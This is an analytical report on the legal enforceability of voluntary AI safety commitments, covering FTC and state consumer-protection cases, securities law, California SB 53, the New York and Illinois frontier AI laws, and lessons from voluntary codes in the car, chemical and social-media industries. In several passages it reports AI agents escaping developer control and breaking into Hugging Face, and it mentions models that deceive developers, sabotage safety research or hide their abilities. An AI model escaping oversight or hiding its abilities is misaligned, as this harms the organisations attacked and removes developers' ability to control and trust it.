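Nobody can yet say whether the signatories are keeping the accord, because the first deadline is 31 December. After that, the best evidence will come from the companies that had the most to change. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024, and Anthropic's current policy already provides for outside review of its risk reports, so an announcement of compliance from either would prove little. A new independent committee at a company that had none would be better evidence, though the summer's incidents gave every board a reason to pay attention and could partly explain the timing. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed ten British principles on responsible AI in early December.

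The quality of the audits will take longer to judge. The six-month progress report that Wang and colleagues proposed for such commitments would be due on 29 March 2027. By then, an auditor hired in December could have looked at some controls but might not have followed a major model from training to release. Desai argues that the real test comes when an assessor finds something the developer doesn't want to hear. Under the accord, that finding goes to a committee of the company's own board. The committee can order more tests, delay the model or judge the risk acceptable, and it doesn't have to tell anyone which it chose.

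## How can a voluntary promise become legally binding?

A voluntary promise can have legal force if it misleads consumers or investors, if it becomes part of a contract, or if a statute requires the company to keep it. California has had such a statute since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Under the California law, the state can penalise a company simply for departing from its own safety framework, although the company writes that framework and can change it.

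### Promises to consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

The best-known case over a published privacy promise involved Facebook, which told users they could keep their information private. In 2011 the FTC alleged that the company had repeatedly let others see and share that information. Facebook settled and accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy controls. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken the order. The penalty came only then because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5, but can obtain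 an order and seek fines if the company breaks it.

The FTC has used section 5 against claims about AI. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. That case was about the product customers were buying, so it was easier than a case about most of the promises in the White House or Seoul texts would be. For example, a promise to share information on risks with other developers probably affects hardly anyone's choice of chatbot, so the FTC would struggle to show that it was material.

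Vague promises are also hard to enforce. If a company promises "robust" testing, the FTC has to prove what a reasonable consumer would take that to mean and that the company did less. Promises about the future are even harder to enforce, because a plan that a company later abandons was not necessarily false when the company announced it. The FTC would usually need evidence that the company never meant to carry out the plan or had no basis for thinking it could. A claim about current practice, such as "outside experts test every model before release", becomes false as soon as the company skips a test and leaves the claim on its website. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer "we aim to test" to "we test".

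The FTC is now examining what AI developers have told consumers. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the inquiry to security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had not previously disclosed. The agency sent both companies subpoenas in October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials could supply the statements that a deception case needs, and the incident records could show whether those statements were true. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has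 not announced a case against either company over the incidents.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce their own bans on deception, and they have moved faster. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that it had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Fortune, 2026). The state's attorney general is suing under its deceptive practices law and also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, attorneys general from several states warned OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

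California's lawsuit comes closest to a test of broken safety promises. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

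OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. Other labs' problems may bear on whether OpenAI was careless, but they don't rebut the charge that it misdescribed its own testing. Pusateri also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

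Even if California wins, the case may not do much to settle whether voluntary promises are legally binding. To prove a public nuisance, the state must show that OpenAI unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares, whatever the company had promised. A court could order OpenAI to contain its agents better on that ground alone.

### Promises to investors

A company that misleads investors about safety can face claims under securities law. In a typical fraud suit, investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring its own cases without proving that investors lost anything.

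The statement doesn't have to appear in a financial report. In 2022 the SEC charged Boeing with misleading investors about its 737 MAX aircraft, and Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying them. After the first of two fatal crashes, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although an internal review had found a safety problem with one of its flight-control functions. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it told the public that its test environments were secure while its engineers knew that agents kept escaping from them.

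Companies have more legal protection when they describe their plans. Since 1995, federal law has shielded many forward-looking statements from investors' lawsuits if the company includes meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, so a developer going public that way has to be more careful in its predictions. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on general phrases such as "committed to safety", because they think no reasonable investor relies on them.

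The SEC's early AI cases were about exaggerated product claims. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges of making false claims about their use of AI. Private investors would find it harder to sue over a broken safety promise unless it led to a loss. If a developer skipped a promised test and nothing went wrong, its share price might not fall as a result, and shareholders would have no damages to claim.

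### Contracts and government purchasing

To form a contract, each side must give or promise something in exchange, and both must intend to be bound. The White House commitments of 2023 are almost certainly not a contract, because the companies made promises and the government made none in return. The copyright code that Britain tried to negotiate would have been closer to a contract, since a developer that followed it could have expected a reasonable licence.

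A customer can turn a public promise into a contractual one by writing it into a purchase contract. For example, a hospital could require a developer to supply outside test results for each new model, and claim damages if it didn't receive them. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but most people accept whatever the developer has written. Outsiders usually can't sue over a contract between two other parties, even if its purpose is to protect the public.

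The False Claims Act makes the government a more powerful customer. A contractor that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, if the statement was material to the payment. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented how well it complied with the cybersecurity rules in its federal contracts.

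No comparable case over an AI safety promise has become public. Agencies could make such a case possible by requiring each supplier to follow its own published framework, though this would bind only developers that want government business. Federal contracts can also weaken safety duties. California's AI safety law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a federal purchasing official could in effect excuse a company from part of the law.

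### California makes the framework binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, avoids most of these problems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* requires a large developer to write, publish and "comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Breaking the framework is a violation, whether or not the company misled anyone or caused harm. None of the White House or summit promises could be enforced directly in this way. The company still has a good deal of choice about what to put in its framework.

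The Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, need to write a framework. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models without writing a framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

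A framework has to address ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from models that the company uses only internally. The Seoul promises cover much the same subjects. But the Act only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each one and sets no minimum. A company could therefore comply while rarely using outside evaluators, as long as its framework says so.

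When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Staff who work on these risks can take concerns to the attorney general, and the Act bans retaliation against them.

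The Act defines "catastrophic" risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The Act does not cover promises about bias or labelling AI images.

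The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, unless it meets another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Act did not cover the OpenAI hack, an omission that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the Act, called a mistake. This probably helps explain why the caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the older laws on unfair competition and nuisance.

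The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The Act doesn't define a single violation, so a court might count several in one episode. For the smallest company required to have a framework, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with fines of up to 3% of turnover under the EU's AI Act.

### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature first passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The final version cut both by 90%. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a later amendment also changed how the law determines which developers have the fullest duties, replacing a test based on computing power with one based on revenue.

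Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 with the same basic design. The table compares the three laws, based on the text of SB 53 and law firms' summaries of the other two.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
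| What they publish | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework, a report on each new model and audit results |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
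| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general |

New York's new office is part of the Department of Financial Services and can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither New York nor Illinois lets private citizens sue over a breach, according to IRMI and Carahsoft. If an attorney general lacks the staff or political will to bring a case, nobody else can sue under these laws.

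The audits in Illinois are the biggest difference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, which the White House accord of September 2026 lacks. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must also keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years. California legislators considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the plan, according to the California State Assembly.

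California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and quarterly summaries for directors. Both also let covered staff use a state hotline. Illinois therefore adds less than Davis Wright Tremaine suggests when it says those three requirements go further than California's.

In California the state has to find breaches without an auditor's help. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) write that the idea behind SB 53 is to let companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check them. They argue that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI's alleged response to Bonta's subpoenas suggests they are right to worry. If the state can't get records about an attack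 already in the news, it will have even more trouble discovering that a company quietly skipped a test.

### Rewriting the promise

A company that doesn't want to keep a promise in its framework can remove the promise. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the Act doesn't ban a weaker framework.

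A company that made unexplained edits today, as Google DeepMind and xAI did in 2025, would probably break the law. Anthropic's long explanation for dropping its promise to pause, by contrast, is the kind of explanation SB 53 requires. The state could act against a dishonest explanation, because the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. But an honest admission that competitors are moving faster would apparently satisfy the requirement.

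Illinois requires companies to update their frameworks every year, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the auditor's task as checking compliance with the law's framework requirements. Audits should therefore expose a company that ignores a promise still in its framework, but an auditor can do little about a promise the company has properly removed. New York largely follows California's approach, but its new office may be able to use its rule-making power to demand fuller explanations of changes to frameworks.

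Penalties also give companies a reason to make their written commitments less specific. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. They also note that it remains legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework under SB 53. A company that promises a specific test takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, so the law could gradually reward the vague wording that made the voluntary promises hard to enforce. Public criticism and customers' demands encourage companies to be more specific, but they don't carry the million-dollar penalty that a broken promise could.

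### The same broken promise in 2024 and 2026

Suppose a California developer with $2 billion in annual revenue publishes a framework. In it, the company promises to have outside experts test every new frontier model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and not to release a model before it has their results. Because a competitor is about to launch a product, the developer releases its next model without the test, but nobody is hurt.

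In 2024 the attorney general's best option would have been the Unfair Competition Law. The state would have had to show that the promise was likely to deceive the public, and it would have had a reasonable case because the promise was specific and still on the company's website on the day of the release. The company would have replied that hardly any customers read its framework and that the framework described a policy rather than a guarantee. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total would have depended heavily on how the court counted violations. Treating the misleading web page as one violation would have capped the penalty at $2,500, while counting one violation for each of 100,000 subscribers would have allowed up to $250 million, though a judge could have set a far lower figure.

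In 2026 the attorney general has to prove only that the framework required the test and that the company released the model without it. The penalty is up to $1 million. At launch the company must also publish a report on how much outside evaluators were involved. A truthful report gives the state most of the evidence for the first violation, while falsely claiming that the evaluators tested the model is a second violation, which raises the maximum penalty to $2 million, or 0.1% of the company's revenue.

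SB 53 therefore makes the case much easier to prove but doesn't necessarily make the penalty larger. The state can also bring the older claim, because the Act adds to companies' duties under other laws.

The result changes if the company deletes the promise the day before release. It then complies with SB 53 as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days, by which time the model may have been on sale for four weeks. The launch report would still show that no outside expert had tested the model for this danger. Customers and journalists could object, but the attorney general could not penalise the company for breaking the promise.

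### The first alleged breach of SB 53

The first public accusation came in February 2026, less than six weeks after the Act took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the framework's "high" threshold for cyber security risk. The Midas Project said that reaching this threshold required safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

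OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber ability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model.

It is awkward for a company to explain what its promise means in the same document that announces the release. When a contract is unclear, courts often read it against the party that wrote it, which here would favour the Midas Project. SB 53 doesn't specify whether courts should treat frameworks the same way. It excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. So if a court preferred the Midas Project's reading,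 OpenAI's sincere belief in its own might not be a complete defence. No court has publicly ruled on this accusation or any other alleged breach of the Act.

### When companies' own warnings reach court

In November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, rather than their promises about safety.

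Such a warning creates no duty by itself, but it can help show that a company understood the risk it was taking. The plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it spent resources responding to the practice. A judge may also hesitate to halt a whole line of research that legislators have chosen to regulate through disclosure. If the suit succeeded because of executives' warnings, other companies' lawyers would probably advise their clients to say less about risk, and the public would lose some of its best information on the subject.

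Companies that make promises together risk being sued. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

To win, the subscribers have to prove that the companies agreed on something and that the agreement unreasonably restrained competition. Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel conduct alone is not enough to get such a case past its first stage. Several executives could each favour a slowdown without any deal between them.

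A real agreement among companies to delay new models would carry much more antitrust risk, even if its only purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Companies can more safely make separate promises to a government, or agree on how to test models while each decides when to release its own. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say that a pause would have to include their competitors, and a joint pause is the kind of promise most exposed to antitrust law.

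Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure companies that want to share test results or warn one another about incidents, but it would not stop customers from suing over an agreed pause, because private plaintiffs can bring antitrust cases regardless of that guidance.

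## What do voluntary codes in other industries show?

Carmakers, chemical companies and social networks made similar voluntary promises long before AI developers did, and researchers have since studied the results. Companies sometimes changed their conduct, mostly when outsiders measured the results and a law seemed likely. They usually did less than they had promised, and in the best-studied case, the companies that signed up cut pollution no faster than those that didn't.

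### What a pledge is worth to a company

Economists usually start with the law a company hopes to avoid. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements that polluters join because legislation may follow if they refuse. In its simplest form, the idea is that a company gains from a pledge when:

cost of the pledge ≤ (chance of a law without the pledge − chance with it) × cost of the law

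Suppose a law would cost a company 100 million and has a 40% chance of passing, so the company's expected cost is 40 million. A pledge that lowers the chance to 10% reduces the expected cost to 10 million, so the company benefits from the pledge if keeping it costs less than 30 million. If keeping it costs 20 million, the company's expected gain is 10 million.

The company will promise less when the threat of a law is weaker. If the chance of a law is only 0.05, even a pledge that removed the threat would be worth no more than 5 million to the company. On this reasoning, a pledge is worth nothing if the law is certain to pass anyway.

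The company doesn't count the public's gains and losses when it decides whether to sign. Suppose the same law would bring the public benefits worth 200 million. If the pledge cuts the law's chance of passing by 0.3, the public loses 60 million on average. If the pledge also brings benefits worth 80 million, in addition to those of any later law, the public has a net gain of 20 million. If it brings only 50 million, the public has a net loss of 10 million, but the company is just as keen to sign. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Segerson and Miceli likewise found that an agreement could leave the environment better or worse off, depending partly on how strong the threat of legislation was and who had more bargaining power.

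Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, are more optimistic about what the public gains from self-regulation. In their model, citizens have to bear the cost of campaigning for a law, and companies can improve their conduct until a campaign is no longer worthwhile. For example, if a campaign would cost citizens 10 million and win them improvements worth 50 million, companies can prevent it by voluntarily providing improvements worth about 40 million. Citizens then do about as well as if they had campaigned and won. Maxwell and colleagues also found some evidence that the threat of regulation affects companies' conduct. Companies released fewer toxic chemicals where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the study used as a measure of the threat.

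But citizens have to know what the companies have actually done. A pledge that appears to provide 40 million in improvements may stop a campaign even if it provides only 5 million.

Whether pledges displace laws depends on what was politically possible. Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several rich countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may instead use such agreements as weak tools when political opposition has already ruled out a tax. A weak agreement is a loss to the public if it displaces a planned tax, but a small gain if no tax was possible.

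Free-riding is also a problem for agreements with an industry, though not for those with a single company. If a law would cost ten companies the same amount, all ten benefit when the threat of it recedes, including any that refused to sign. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies still have reason to join when the government explicitly threatens a tax, although others free-ride.

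### The carmakers' carbon dioxide promise

In March 1998, ACEA, the European carmakers' association, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. According to DieselNet, this was 25% below the 1995 level of 186 grams. Japanese and Korean manufacturers promised to reach the same figure by 2009. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reported that the companies made the promise to avoid EU legislation.

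The promise was easier to check than most voluntary commitments because it had a number, a date and a standard laboratory test, and the European Commission reported on progress every year. The Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) gives ACEA's average as 163.7 grams in 2003, better than its interim goal of 165 to 170. Progress then slowed to about 1.4 grams a year until 2007. In 2008 the average was 153.4 grams, so the companies had made roughly 70% of the cut they had promised. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers also missed their target, but by less than four grams.

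Some of the improvement would probably have happened without the promise. Diesel cars emitted less carbon dioxide than petrol cars, and their share of sales rose from 31% in 2000 to 52% in 2007. That switch could account for up to about a quarter of the fall in average emissions over those years. Carmakers may have promoted diesel partly to meet their target, but we can't tell how much of the switch was due to the promise because there is no comparable group of carmakers that didn't make one.

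The target also applied to all ACEA members' cars together. No single manufacturer had promised to reach 140 grams, so none had clearly broken a promise when the association missed the target.

In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a binding limit. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer a target adjusted for the weight of its cars. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, calculates that a manufacturer 16 grams over its target would owe €1,280 per car, at a time when the average car cost €22,250.

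ACEA's average fell by about six grams a year in the two years after the announcement, four times as fast as before. Some of this happened because the financial crisis and government payments for scrapping old cars led people to buy smaller cars. Reynaert separated improvements in technology from changes in the size and power of cars, and found that technology improved twice as fast after the announcement.

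Only 30% of that extra progress occurred in real driving. Manufacturers achieved the rest by gaming the laboratory tests. In Reynaert's simulation, the regulation cut real emissions by 5%, although its target was 18%. The binding target and large fines made companies respond, but they also made cheating more profitable, and the car-producing countries were slow to detect the cheating.

The eleven years between the voluntary promise and the law suggest that the promise delayed it, though it is hard to be sure. But the promise also set a numerical target, which made failure obvious. The campaign group Transport & Environment wrote in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that the carmakers' failure was clear by 2006 and inspired the binding targets. Legislators also built the regulation on the system the EU had created to monitor the promise.

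### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members of the association had to adopt it. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own goals. For instance, members promised an "ongoing reduction" in waste without saying how much. Companies also assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

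In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. US law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belonged to the programme, so the researchers could compare members with non-members. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and industry.

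Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly. King and Lenox are cautious about the slower improvement because it disappeared when they controlled for fixed differences between companies.

Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could therefore have reported a large drop in its emissions since joining and credited Responsible Care, but the comparison with non-members shows that this claim would have been unjustified.

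In the programme's defence, the industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, although the members did not. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. More generally, members and non-members both face the threat of regulation, so comparing the two groups can miss some of that threat's effect.

Later research found worse results for pollution and much better results for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods meant to correct for the kinds of company that join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut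 the likelihood of accidents by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. Another method gave a much smaller reduction of about 0.7 accidents per 100 plants.

Self-interest may explain the difference. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and can kill its staff, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. A programme that spreads good practice can help companies do what already benefits them, even if it can't make them do anything else. Companies likewise had more to gain from Britain's cyber security code for AI than from the copyright code, which they and rights holders never agreed on.

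### Outside audits without a target

From 2005, Responsible Care required members to get certification from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents.

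These results partly conflict with the advice King drew from his research. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he lists third-party checks among the features of more successful programmes, along with impartial evaluation and pressure from campaigners or governments. The most likely explanation is that an auditor can only check what the programme requires. A company that has promised to have a process for reducing waste can pass an audit without reducing any. The September 2026 White House accord has a similar weakness, because it sets no common standard for its auditors.

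The nuclear power industry had more success with self-regulation, according to the scholar Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute could turn to a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It gave the commission its assessment of a plant twice, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, but his evidence is a detailed case study that has no comparison group of operators outside the institute.

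### Testing social networks on hate speech

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code on illegal hate speech with the European Commission. They promised to review most reports within 24 hours and to remove illegal posts. Unusually for a voluntary code, outsiders repeatedly tested whether the companies complied. In each round, organisations in several countries reported posts they considered illegal, then recorded how quickly each company replied and whether it removed the post.

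The table shows the share of reported posts that the three largest platforms in the tests removed, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

| Test results published | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| May 2017 | 66.5% | 66.0% | 37.4% |
| January 2018 | 79.8% | 75.0% | 45.7% |
| February 2019 | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% |
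| June 2020 | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% |
| October 2021 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| November 2022 | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% |

Early on, Facebook's removal rate more than doubled in about five months. Publishing the companies' results side by side may well have helped, since each could see whether it was doing worse than a competitor. But German ministers were also threatening legislation, and in June 2017 Germany's parliament passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to deal with illegal posts. The tests can't show how much of the improvement came from the code and how much from the threat of legislation.

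The improvement didn't last. The share of reports that companies reviewed within 24 hours fell from 90.4% in 2020 to 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022. All the companies still met their commitment, because they had promised to review only a majority of reports in that time, a target low enough to allow a large decline.

Economists' reasoning about threats may explain the decline. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, a binding law on online platforms, in December 2020. By spring 2022 it was clear that the law would pass, so companies could no longer prevent it by achieving good results under the code. Staffing or changes in the kinds of post reported could also explain the fall.

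The averages also suggest better results than an ordinary user would have got. In 2022 the companies' removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher when organisations reported posts through special channels for trusted reporters than when they used the ordinary ones. A higher removal rate is also not always better. Facebook disagreed with the testers about 15.5% of the reported posts, and some of those posts may have been lawful.

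A revised version of the code became part of the Digital Services Act's framework in January 2025, according to the European Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. Signatories now promise their best efforts to review at least two-thirds of reports from the testing organisations within 24 hours. The companies' 2022 average was just below two-thirds.

### The disinformation code and the companies that left

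Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed an EU code on disinformation in October 2018. Their promises included making political advertising more transparent, closing fake accounts and helping researchers. A panel of media organisations, consumer groups and academics complained that the text had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement. The European Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and found that companies applied it unevenly and that nobody had good enough data to judge the results.

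The companies reported many figures, such as how many fake accounts they had closed. But a rise in closures can mean that a company is looking harder or that there are more fake accounts to find. Without an independent estimate of how much disinformation people saw, no one could tell whether the code reduced it.

A much longer version of the code in June 2022 had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and standard reporting measures. By then the Digital Services Act was nearly law, and the drafters expected the code to become a recognised way for large platforms to reduce risks under the Act. Signatories could still choose which commitments to accept, and they could leave.

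Twitter left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023. This freed it from the code's commitments, but it still had to comply with the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under the Act, partly over its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, which the code also covers.

The code gained formal status under the Act in July 2025. The outside auditors that the largest platforms must hire each year then had to check the commitments those platforms had signed. Before the change, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Giving the code more legal weight made the remaining promises easier to enforce, but it also gave companies a reason to make fewer of them. Similarly,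 xAI signed only one chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

### Privacy groups walk out

A convened group can also continue after one side leaves. In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, brought companies and privacy groups together to write a code for the commercial use of facial recognition. Sixteen months later, nine privacy and consumer groups quit. They said industry representatives would not agree that a company should need permission even to identify a stranger by name on a public street.

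The remaining participants finished their guidance in June 2016. They encouraged companies to tell people when they used facial recognition, but did not make consent a general requirement. Unlike Britain's copyright group, they produced a text, but only after the people most likely to object had left. Nobody set up a way to measure whether companies followed the guidance.

The privacy groups could leave rather than accept a weak code because some legal protection already existed. Since 2008, Illinois had required companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces, and it let individuals sue. Facebook eventually paid $650 million to settle a case under that law.

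### What went with measured change

The table sets out the features of each case. "Threat or sanction" refers to pressure from governments or from the programme itself.

| Case | Numerical target | Outside measurement | Threat or sanction | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' 1998 promise | Yes, for the whole group | Official test data | Threat of a law | About 70% of the promised cut | Before and after |
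| EU car regulation | Yes, for each manufacturer | Official tests that companies could game | Fines | Large cut in tests, small cut on the road | Statistical model |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No | Legally required emissions reports | Little used | No faster fall in pollution, fewer accidents | Comparison with non-members |
| Responsible Care with certification | No | The same reports, plus auditors | Certification required | No discernible further effect | Comparison with non-members |
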